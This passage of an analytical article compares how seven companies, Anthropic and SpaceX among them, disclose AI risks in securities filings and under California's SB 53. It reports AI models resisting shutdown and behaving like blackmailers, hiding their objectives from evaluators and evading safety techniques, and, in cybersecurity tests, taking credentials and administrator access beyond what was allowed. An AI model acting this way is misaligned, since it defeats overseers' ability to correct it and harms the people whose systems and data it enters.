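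A company's chief executive and chief financial officer must certify that each 10-K and 10-Q contains no material misstatement or misleading omission. Zuckerberg certifies Meta's filings, so it is fair to ask why their risk factors are narrower than his letter. Hassabis does not certify Alphabet's filings, and he may disagree with the people who do.

### California's law on catastrophic risk

The frameworks were voluntary until recently. Most grew out of commitments that AI companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, made parts of this practice a legal duty when it took effect in January 2026.

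The act defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. FindLaw reproduces the same definition from California's labor code. The model must also have done at least one of the following:

- given expert-level help with making or releasing a CBRN weapon
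- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user

This list largely overlaps with the severe forms of misuse and loss of control that the risk factors omit. But the single-incident rule excludes a lot of harm. If a chatbot contributed to 200 suicides over several years, each death would probably count as a separate incident.

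The act differs most from securities law in what it counts as a loss. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, a fall in the value of shares does not count as property damage, so SB 53 excludes the loss that Item 105 is about. "Material" therefore means different things in the two laws. A $1 billion incident would meet California's threshold, but even if Microsoft paid for all of it, the cost would equal only 0.3% of the company's annual revenue.

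All frontier developers must publish a transparency report when they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model, according to the National Law Review. Large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. For each new frontier model, they must summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators, according to Mayer Brown (2025). They must also send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally, by default every three months. Investors will therefore often have a recent safety document to compare with a 10-Q.

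AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the text of the act, also forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. The ban presumably covers statements in a 10-K, since it is not limited to safety documents. The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is tiny for companies of this size, but a finding that one of them had misled the public about catastrophic risk would do far more harm by damaging its reputation.

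Of the five companies, Alphabet mentions SB 53 most clearly to investors. It names the act in its 10-K for 2025 but does not explain what a catastrophic risk is. Microsoft names the act in its safety framework, but its filings, like those of Nvidia and Amazon, refer to such laws only in general terms.

### What shareholders have asked for

Shareholders can put proposals to a vote at a company's annual meeting, and some have used them to ask for more disclosure about AI. In December 2023, Arjuna Capital, an investment firm, asked Microsoft for an annual report on false information that people create or spread with AI. The report was to assess "risks to public welfare" as well as risks to Microsoft's operations and finances, so it would cover harm to outsiders even if shareholders lost nothing.

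Microsoft's board opposed the proposal, arguing that the company already reported on the subject and planned to publish more about how it governs AI. About 21% of the votes were in favor. Microsoft has since published yearly reports on responsible AI, though it had committed to do so before the vote.

Alphabet's shareholders voted on a similar proposal in June 2024. The board again recommended voting against it, citing existing policies and reports, and about 18% of votes supported it. That figure understates support among ordinary investors, because Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold just over half of the voting power. If both voted against the proposal, more than a third of the remaining votes supported it.

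Proposals like these are advisory, so even a majority would not have forced either company to act. But a fifth of the votes is substantial for a proposal the board opposes, and it is some evidence that investors want information the 10-K does not give them. Neither proposal dealt with weapons or loss of control, so the votes don't show how many shareholders would want to read about those risks.

### Whether a difference is a contradiction

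A company can reasonably describe a danger in its safety framework and leave it out of its 10-K, because the two documents have different readers and different legal tests. Safety researchers, governments and customers read a framework to learn what a model might be able to do without precautions, while investors read a 10-K to learn what might reduce the value of their shares even with precautions in place. A company can consistently believe both that an unprotected model could help someone make a weapon and that its safeguards make this too unlikely to be material.

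The frameworks support this reply. Meta says the catastrophic outcomes in its framework "need not reflect current capabilities of our models", and many thresholds in the other frameworks describe abilities that a model may never reach, so setting a threshold doesn't amount to admitting that a disaster is likely. The frameworks are also public, so repeating them in the filings might add little to the total mix of information.

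The reply is weaker when the company already warns investors about other remote disasters. Microsoft and Meta warn about terrorism and pandemics, which they can neither cause nor prevent. If those risks are worth including, an attack carried out with one of their own models seems worth including too, especially since they could be blamed for it.

A company would contradict itself if, for example, it told investors that a danger was hypothetical after its own tests had found it. Google came somewhat closer to this than the other companies in 2025, when it reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached its alert threshold for help with cyberattacks. But the model had not reached the critical level, and the alert did not mean that an attack had occurred. Alphabet later told investors that attacks "increasingly use AI", which was true but much less informative than Google's report.

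Microsoft has pledged to pause development if it cannot make a model safe enough, and Alphabet, Meta and Amazon have each set conditions under which they would hold back a release. None of the four mentions its pledge in the AI warnings it gives investors, though they do warn that a government might restrict their models. The different legal tests do not explain this omission. A company that kept its pledge could lose sales to competitors while its data centers sat partly idle, which is the kind of business risk that Item 105 covers.

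## The Anthropic and SpaceX prospectuses, and why the five write differently

None of the five companies explicitly warns investors that AI could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, raised the possibility of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in the prospectus it filed on October 26, 2026. SpaceX, the rocket company that acquired Elon Musk's AI developer xAI in February 2026, had issued a prospectus a few months earlier, with AI warnings that resemble Meta's much more than Anthropic's.

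Item 105 applies to both prospectuses and 10-Ks, so all seven companies wrote their risk factors under the same instructions. Any explanation of why the five leave out the worst dangers must also be consistent with what Anthropic and SpaceX wrote.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic sent the SEC a confidential draft of its prospectus on June 1. Risk factors fill 93 of the 335 pages in the public version, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's prospectus (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). Anthropic's risk section contains 69,800 words (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). Meta's contained 15,600 when the company went public in 2012.

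The passage on humanity's survival is more guarded than the headlines about it. Anthropic writes that "concerns have been raised" inside and outside the company that advanced AI could threaten human survival without proper safeguards and oversight (quoted in ABC News, *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*, 2026). Anthropic thus reports the concern without saying whether it agrees. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice.

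Anthropic's filing is milder than what some of its staff say in public. In September, Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science work, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", as The State of AI reported. Some of the larger companies' filings are also milder than what their own people say in public.

Anthropic is more direct about how people might lose control of AI. It warns that AI systems could take harmful actions "independently and at scale without human intervention". It attributes this risk to misalignment (goals that differ from what people intended), mistakes in specifying a goal, and attempts by a system to preserve itself. Mills reports that Anthropic also says AI models, including its own, have resisted shutdown and behaved in ways resembling blackmail.

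One of these warnings concerns Anthropic's own use of Claude, which writes a large and growing share of the company's code and does more and more of its research, including safety research. A misaligned model could undermine that work, plant weaknesses in future models or end up operating "outside of our intended controls", according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. None of the five companies describes a similar danger to investors, though Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta do in their safety frameworks.

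Anthropic also explains why its tests may fail. In a September draft, it said that models may be aware of being evaluated, which creates "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026). In the October version, Anthropic added that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, for example by concealing their objectives, so it may become less able to measure their alignment. Alphabet tells investors only that its testing may miss some failures.

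Anthropic writes about weapons in the past tense. It says its most capable models "have demonstrated" abilities that could meaningfully help people trying to develop chemical, biological or other dangerous weapons. It also says its safeguards are incomplete and that people have already bypassed them.

The most concrete disclosure is that four models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. One used a password it had discovered to become an administrator, then collected more credentials, changed settings and viewed someone's personal information. Anthropic says it found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks or trying to evade oversight. On that account, the incidents caused external harm but were only partly a loss of control, because the models did something nobody wanted but did not resist correction.

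### SpaceX repeats the older warnings

SpaceX's AI warnings mostly repeat sentences that bigger companies had already used. The main list of AI risks in SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) runs from harmful content to export controls, and most of it matches Meta's list in the same order. SpaceX also uses Meta's phrase when it says it may lack "insight into, or control over" what third parties do with its AI. Like Alphabet, it says it may not find all AI failures "before they arise". It opens its risk factors with the same disclaimer about past events that Amazon and Microsoft use.

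SpaceX added "sycophancy", the tendency of chatbots to flatter users or agree with them, and "AI deception", which it does not define. It also says that third parties "have in the past used" AI technologies such as its own for improper purposes, whereas Meta says only that it cannot guarantee this won't happen.

The most specific passages are about Grok, xAI's chatbot. SpaceX says that features such as Grok's "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes carry heightened risks, including exploitative images. It discloses investigations and lawsuits over allegations that people used its AI to make explicit images without consent or content that sexualized children. It also says that it has already lost access to certain markets because of regulatory sanctions, and could again. *SpaceX Warns Probes Into xAI Could Limit Market Access*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, singled out this warning about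 market access.

SpaceX warns plainly that its rockets could kill people. One heading includes "human injury or death", and the text below it mentions "loss of control" of a vehicle returning to Earth over populated land. Its risk factors on AI regulation, AI output and computer security don't warn as directly that AI could kill people. They refer only to activities that threaten people's safety, in a phrase close to Meta's.

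The table applies the same tests as the comparison of the five companies.

| Company | Commercial | Legal | Reputational | Misuse | Loss of control | Catastrophic harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Explicit | Explicit | Explicit | Explicit | Explicit | Explicit |
| SpaceX | Explicit | Explicit | Explicit | Explicit | Partial | Partial |

SpaceX's two partial marks are generous. "AI deception" could mean a model that misleads its overseers or a scam that uses a cloned voice. The mark for catastrophic harm is based on a warning that government restrictions or unrest could follow if people see AI as "significantly disruptive to society". A strict reader would mark both columns absent, which would put SpaceX level with Amazon.

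OpenAI's prospectus would be a useful third case because Microsoft owns a large part of the company. Two law firms were working on OpenAI's listing in September, according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026), a column that also includes some satirical risk factors.

### Where the warnings end

Whenever one of the five companies warns that AI could harm other people, it goes on to describe a loss to itself. Anthropic mostly does the same, judging by the passages that Ortutay and Nolan quote or summarize.

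| Hazard | Kind of harm | Where the warning ends |
|---|---|---|
| Models improve faster than safety measures | Loss of control; misuse | Regulation, a damaged reputation, harm to the business |
| AI speeds up research until Anthropic cannot properly test new models | Loss of control | Harm to the business |
| Claude misbehaves while doing Anthropic's own work | Loss of control | Undermined research, weaknesses in systems and future models |
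| Outsiders misuse Claude and safeguards fail | Misuse | Harm to the company |
| Any developer's AI causes a serious incident | External harm | Public backlash and sweeping regulation that hurt Anthropic |
| A catastrophic AI incident occurs | Catastrophic harm | Insurers may be unable to cover the cost |
| AI concentrates power and wealth | External harm | Lost trust, harm to society, international instability |

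Six of the seven end in some loss or cost to Anthropic. The last ends in harm to the world, at least in the sentence Nolan quotes. SpaceX's warnings about harmful output end in investigations, liability and damage to its brand.

Anthropic was under the same disclosure rule as the five, and it found a business consequence for nearly every danger, including extinction. This weakens one common explanation for the five companies' silence, that risk factors should cover losses to shareholders and not harm to outsiders. Under that rule, a company can still describe a catastrophe if it ends the warning with the effect on its business.

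The explanation may still apply to harms for which nobody would blame the company. But Anthropic says an incident at one developer could turn the public and regulators against all developers, so a company could lose business even from those harms. Microsoft already warns that other companies' mistakes could put people off AI products, and it could lose many customers if another company's model helped someone make a weapon.

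Anthropic has another reason to write about outsiders. Martin Cid Magazine notes that it is a public benefit corporation, legally bound to a mission as well as to profit. An AI disaster would therefore mean failing in that mission, and investors need to know that the company's directors may give up some profit to avoid one.

### What stricter liability can explain

A company takes a bigger legal risk with a prospectus than with a 10-K. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets people who bought the shares sue if the registration statement, which contains the prospectus, included a material falsehood when it took effect or left out a material fact that the rules required.

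Under Rule 10b-5, shareholders must show that the company meant to deceive them or was reckless. Under Section 11, they don't need to show either, and the company can't defend itself by proving it was careful. But directors, the officers who sign the registration statement and the banks that sell the shares can avoid liability if they prove they investigated properly.

Suppose an investor buys at the offering price of $80 and sues when the shares are worth $50. The investor can claim up to $30 a share, minus any part of the fall that the company proves had another cause. In a large offering, that could total billions of dollars.

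Section 11 also lets investors sue over the kind of omission that, after the Supreme Court's decision in *Macquarie*, they can't sue over under Rule 10b-5(b). Congress excluded initial public offerings from the protection it gave to forecasts in 1995, so a company going public has to rely on the courts' own "bespeaks caution" doctrine. These rules give everyone involved in an offering a reason to add another warning. Those involved in Anthropic's included four of the largest banks in the world, according to The State of AI.

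SpaceX faced the same law, though, and did not write warnings as extreme as Anthropic's, so liability is probably not the main reason for them. Liability better explains the length of these documents. Quantinuum, a quantum computing company that does not develop frontier AI models, has 50,400 words of risk factors in Mills' chart, nearly three-quarters of Anthropic's total. The threat of lawsuits may also explain why both Anthropic and SpaceX admit that people have already misused AI.

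Section 11 can also apply to the five. When a listed company sells bonds to the public, its latest 10-K usually becomes part of the bonds' registration statement. Meta, Alphabet and Amazon have sold bonds while paying for data centers, so their lawyers have to consider the stricter standard too.

Anthropic's first 10-K will be a better test of why its prospectus includes the passages on loss of control and weapons, because most of the legal pressure of the offering will be gone. If the company cuts the passages, liability was probably an important reason for including them. If it keeps them, the reason probably lies in the company itself.

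### Whether it matters how much of the business is AI

Anthropic sells almost nothing but AI, while Amazon also runs shops, warehouses and an advertising business, so Amazon could survive an AI failure that would ruin a specialist. This argument works well for incidents of moderate size. A $1 billion loss would equal about 6% of Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026, which Mowshowitz puts at $16.8 billion, but about 1% of Microsoft's average quarterly revenue.

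It works less well for catastrophes. If one of Microsoft's models helped someone kill thousands of people, the lawsuits, new laws and lost customers would matter even to a company of Microsoft's size.

Nvidia is a problem for this explanation too. Its sales depend on AI spending more than those of the other four, yet it is marked absent for both loss of control and catastrophic harm. Nvidia could argue that it mainly sells chips and does not decide how people use them, but SpaceX cannot say the same about Grok. AI accounted for $12.7 billion of SpaceX's $20.7 billion in capital spending in 2025, and about three-quarters of its capital spending in the first quarter of 2026. The AI division's 2025 operating loss of $6.4 billion exceeded the whole company's. SpaceX's investors were heavily exposed to AI, yet the prospectus still gave them the familiar list of harms.

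How much of a company's business is AI may therefore explain how many pages it gives to the subject, but it does not explain why SpaceX and Anthropic describe such different dangers from AI.

### What rules and lawyers discourage

Item 105 discourages companies from listing risks that could apply to any company. The general risk of an AI catastrophe may be generic in this sense, since a pandemic that began with help from an AI model would hurt a supermarket too. But a frontier developer also faces the risk that its own model might provide the help. That risk is more specific to the company than the ordinary disasters already in its risk factors, so the rule against generic risks cannot be the reason for leaving it out.

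Fear of other lawsuits is a more plausible explanation. A warning protects a company against lawsuits by shareholders, but it can help other plaintiffs. Suppose a victim of an attack sued a developer whose model had assisted the attacker. A warning in the developer's 10-K that its models could do this would help prove the company knew of the danger. Regulators could use the same warning to argue for restrictions.

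If companies were worried about this, they would keep their warnings broad and avoid admitting to particular incidents. Several of their disclosures fit this pattern. In 2026, Microsoft removed the examples from its paragraph on misuse. Alphabet has not said that any of its listed AI harms have occurred, and Nvidia writes about smuggling mainly in terms of false allegations. Microsoft's admission that it has "experienced" AI incidents fits less well, though it gives no details that a plaintiff could use.

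However, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Amazon have already published much of this material in their safety frameworks, which a victim's lawyer can quote, so repeating it in a 10-K would give the lawyer little new. Anthropic evidently accepted the risk, since it told investors that its models have already demonstrated dangerous capabilities. It may have more to lose by contradicting its public statements than by repeating them.

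Nobody outside the companies can settle this, because legal advice is confidential. It remains a reasonable explanation for vague wording, but a weaker one for complete silence.

### Belief, habit and marketing

The leaders of these companies disagree about how dangerous AI is, and their opinions affect what counts as material. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%, Nolan reports. Anthropic was worth $965 billion in June, according to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026). Under the Supreme Court's test of probability and magnitude, a 10% chance of losing all of that is an expected loss of $96.5 billion. Someone who thought the chance was one in a million would calculate an expected loss of only $965,000.

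The explanation fits Anthropic and Nvidia well. A chief executive who has published a figure like Amodei's could hardly argue in court that the risk was too remote to mention. Jensen Huang, who has criticized such predictions, could credibly make that argument for Nvidia.

A chief executive's concern about a danger is evidently not enough to get it into a company's filing. Musk, who runs SpaceX, has warned for more than a decade that AI could threaten humanity's survival, but the company's main AI risk factors contain no such warning.

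Most discussions of risk factors probably understate the role of habit. Lawyers start from text that the SEC and the courts have already examined, and SpaceX's prospectus seems to have been written that way. A warning about AI that resists its overseers has no such history, so someone inside the company has to want it, draft it and defend it against colleagues who prefer the standard version. Anthropic has many employees who would do that. At a company with several other businesses, a standard list may go through because nobody objects.

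Bloomberg reports that critics accuse Anthropic of using its warnings as "doom marketing", which means advertising its products by suggesting that they are dangerously good. The State of AI points out that existential risk has also helped to set Anthropic apart from its competitors. Anthropic tells investors that making AI safe is a collective responsibility and that "the market will reward it".

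Zitelmann observes in *SpaceX IPO prospectus is notably vague on Musk's long-term ambitions* that a prospectus is meant to sell shares as well as to limit legal liability. Anthropic's prospectus includes a letter to investors in which its founders describe a company created largely to help the world gain AI's benefits and avoid its dangers. A reader could easily conclude that AI's dangers are a reason to buy the shares.

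But if Anthropic's main purpose were marketing, it would have little reason to put the most frightening claim in a brief, impersonal sentence. Mowshowitz thinks the company was trying to sound as normal as possible, which is nearly the opposite of doom marketing. Anthropic also told investors in the September draft that the returns on its safety spending were unclear.

Anthropic has also lost business because of its caution. After it refused to let the US government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, President Trump said in February that he had directed federal agencies to stop using its technology. The Department of War then designated the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the designation in September, and the company has asked the full court to rehear the case. Anthropic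 warns investors that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" whoever wins.

No single explanation fits all seven companies. The most convincing explanation for Anthropic's wording is that its leaders believe in the danger, have said so in public and run a company whose customers expect to hear about it. Companies where any of these three conditions is missing, such as SpaceX and Alphabet, seem to use the standard wording. Marketing probably affects how prominently Anthropic discusses safety, but it does not explain why the company disclosed that its own models broke into other organizations' systems.

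### Whether a longer warning tells investors more

Anthropic's risk factors would take nearly five hours to read at 240 words a minute. Mowshowitz says such filings are mostly repetitive boilerplate, but that parts of them deserve attention. A long list of risks may hide an important warning among trivial ones, as the Supreme Court feared in *TSC*.

Studies of other filings suggest that the wording of risk factors matters to investors and analysts. In *The Benefits of Specific Risk-Factor Disclosures*, Hope, Hu and Lu (2016) measured how specific the risk factors in 10-Ks were. They used software to count details such as names, places, dates and amounts, then divided the count by the total number of words. Share prices reacted more strongly to the more specific filings, and analysts were better able to assess those companies' risk.

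Hanley and Hoberg (2010) found a similar pattern among companies going public. In *The Information Content of IPO Prospectuses*, they separated text that resembled other recent prospectuses from text specific to the company. Companies with more specific text set offer prices closer to what the market would pay.

*Lazy Prices* (Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, 2020) compared each company's reports with its earlier ones. Companies that made large changes to their wording went on to have lower stock returns than companies that changed little, and changes to the risk factors were especially informative. Prices barely moved when the changed reports came out, which suggests that most investors had not noticed.

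These are correlations, and none of the three studies looked at AI warnings. A company may write specifically because it has an unusual problem, and the problem itself may move the share price. Still, the results support reading for detail and changes instead of counting pages.

By that standard, Anthropic's most famous sentence is one of its least informative. It has no date, amount or named event, and could appear almost unchanged in any AI developer's prospectus. The account of the four models is far more useful, because an investor can ask what Anthropic has changed since and whether the people affected might sue. SpaceX does well on this measure when it names Grok's modes and the regulators investigating them, even though its risk factors take up less than half as many pages as Anthropic's.

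Investors may also have little use for a warning about extinction, because they can't hedge against it. Mark Malek, chief investment officer at Siebert, worries more about operational and security failures, according to Axios' *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (2026). His example is CrowdStrike, a security company whose faulty software update wiped out a good part of its market value. An investor can prepare for such a failure by holding fewer shares or asking about testing.

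This is a fair objection to the sentence about existential risk, but much of what Anthropic says about loss of control concerns smaller events. A model that puts a flaw in its successor, or breaks into a customer's network, could cause the kind of operational failure that Malek has in mind.

Even a long prospectus can omit important information. Anthropic did not say in the September draft how much it spends on safety research, although it had reported elsewhere that safety took about 6% of its AI research computing in a sample week in July. Before SpaceX filed, two former OpenAI employees and several nonprofits warned investors of "unpriced risks" at xAI, including a poor safety record, according to Encode. Four days after SpaceX's shares began trading on June 12, the shareholder group SOC Investment Group told the SEC that the company had failed to mention the departure of xAI's co-founders,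 according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026).

### The five companies' stakes in Anthropic and OpenAI

Four of the five have invested in Anthropic or OpenAI, or agreed to, so they share some of the risks described in Anthropic's prospectus. Microsoft owns about a quarter of OpenAI. Amazon and Google, two of Anthropic's earlier backers, each committed billions of dollars. In November 2025, Microsoft announced that it would invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Nvidia up to $10 billion. Meta does not appear to hold a stake in either company.

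A serious incident at Anthropic could hurt Amazon in several ways at once. Amazon's stake in the company would lose value. Anthropic might rent less computing power from AWS, and AWS customers might stop using Claude through Amazon's service. Regulators might also respond by restricting all frontier models, including Amazon's. A large loss on the stake would show in Amazon's accounts, as its gains did in 2025.

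Anthropic, in turn, names Microsoft and SpaceX among the few customers that provide a large part of its revenue and warns that losing even one could hurt it, Ortutay reports. SpaceX therefore buys from a company that competes with xAI. An investor who holds shares in several of these companies to spread risk may be less diversified than the number of companies suggests.

In their annual reports, Microsoft and Amazon describe these ties as financial and commercial. Neither warns that an AI developer it has invested in might lose control of a model or help someone build a weapon. Amazon's omission is more notable because its safety framework does not cover Claude, and its 10-K does not mention misuse of any model it sells.

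A company that invests in Anthropic does not have to repeat Anthropic's risk factors in its own filings. It must disclose a risk only if the risk is material to its own shareholders, and a stake worth a small fraction of the company's value may not meet that test. However, the stakes have grown, and Anthropic's warnings have been public since October 26.

The 10-Qs for the quarter to September 30 were due by November 9, two weeks after Anthropic filed the public version of its prospectus, so they are the first in which Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon could have responded to it. Searching each one for "Anthropic" and "OpenAI" is a quick way to check whether they did. If the names appear only in the notes on investments, the company is reporting the value of its stake without describing the dangers to its own investors. Nvidia's latest 10-Q, for the quarter ending in July, came out before the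 prospectus.
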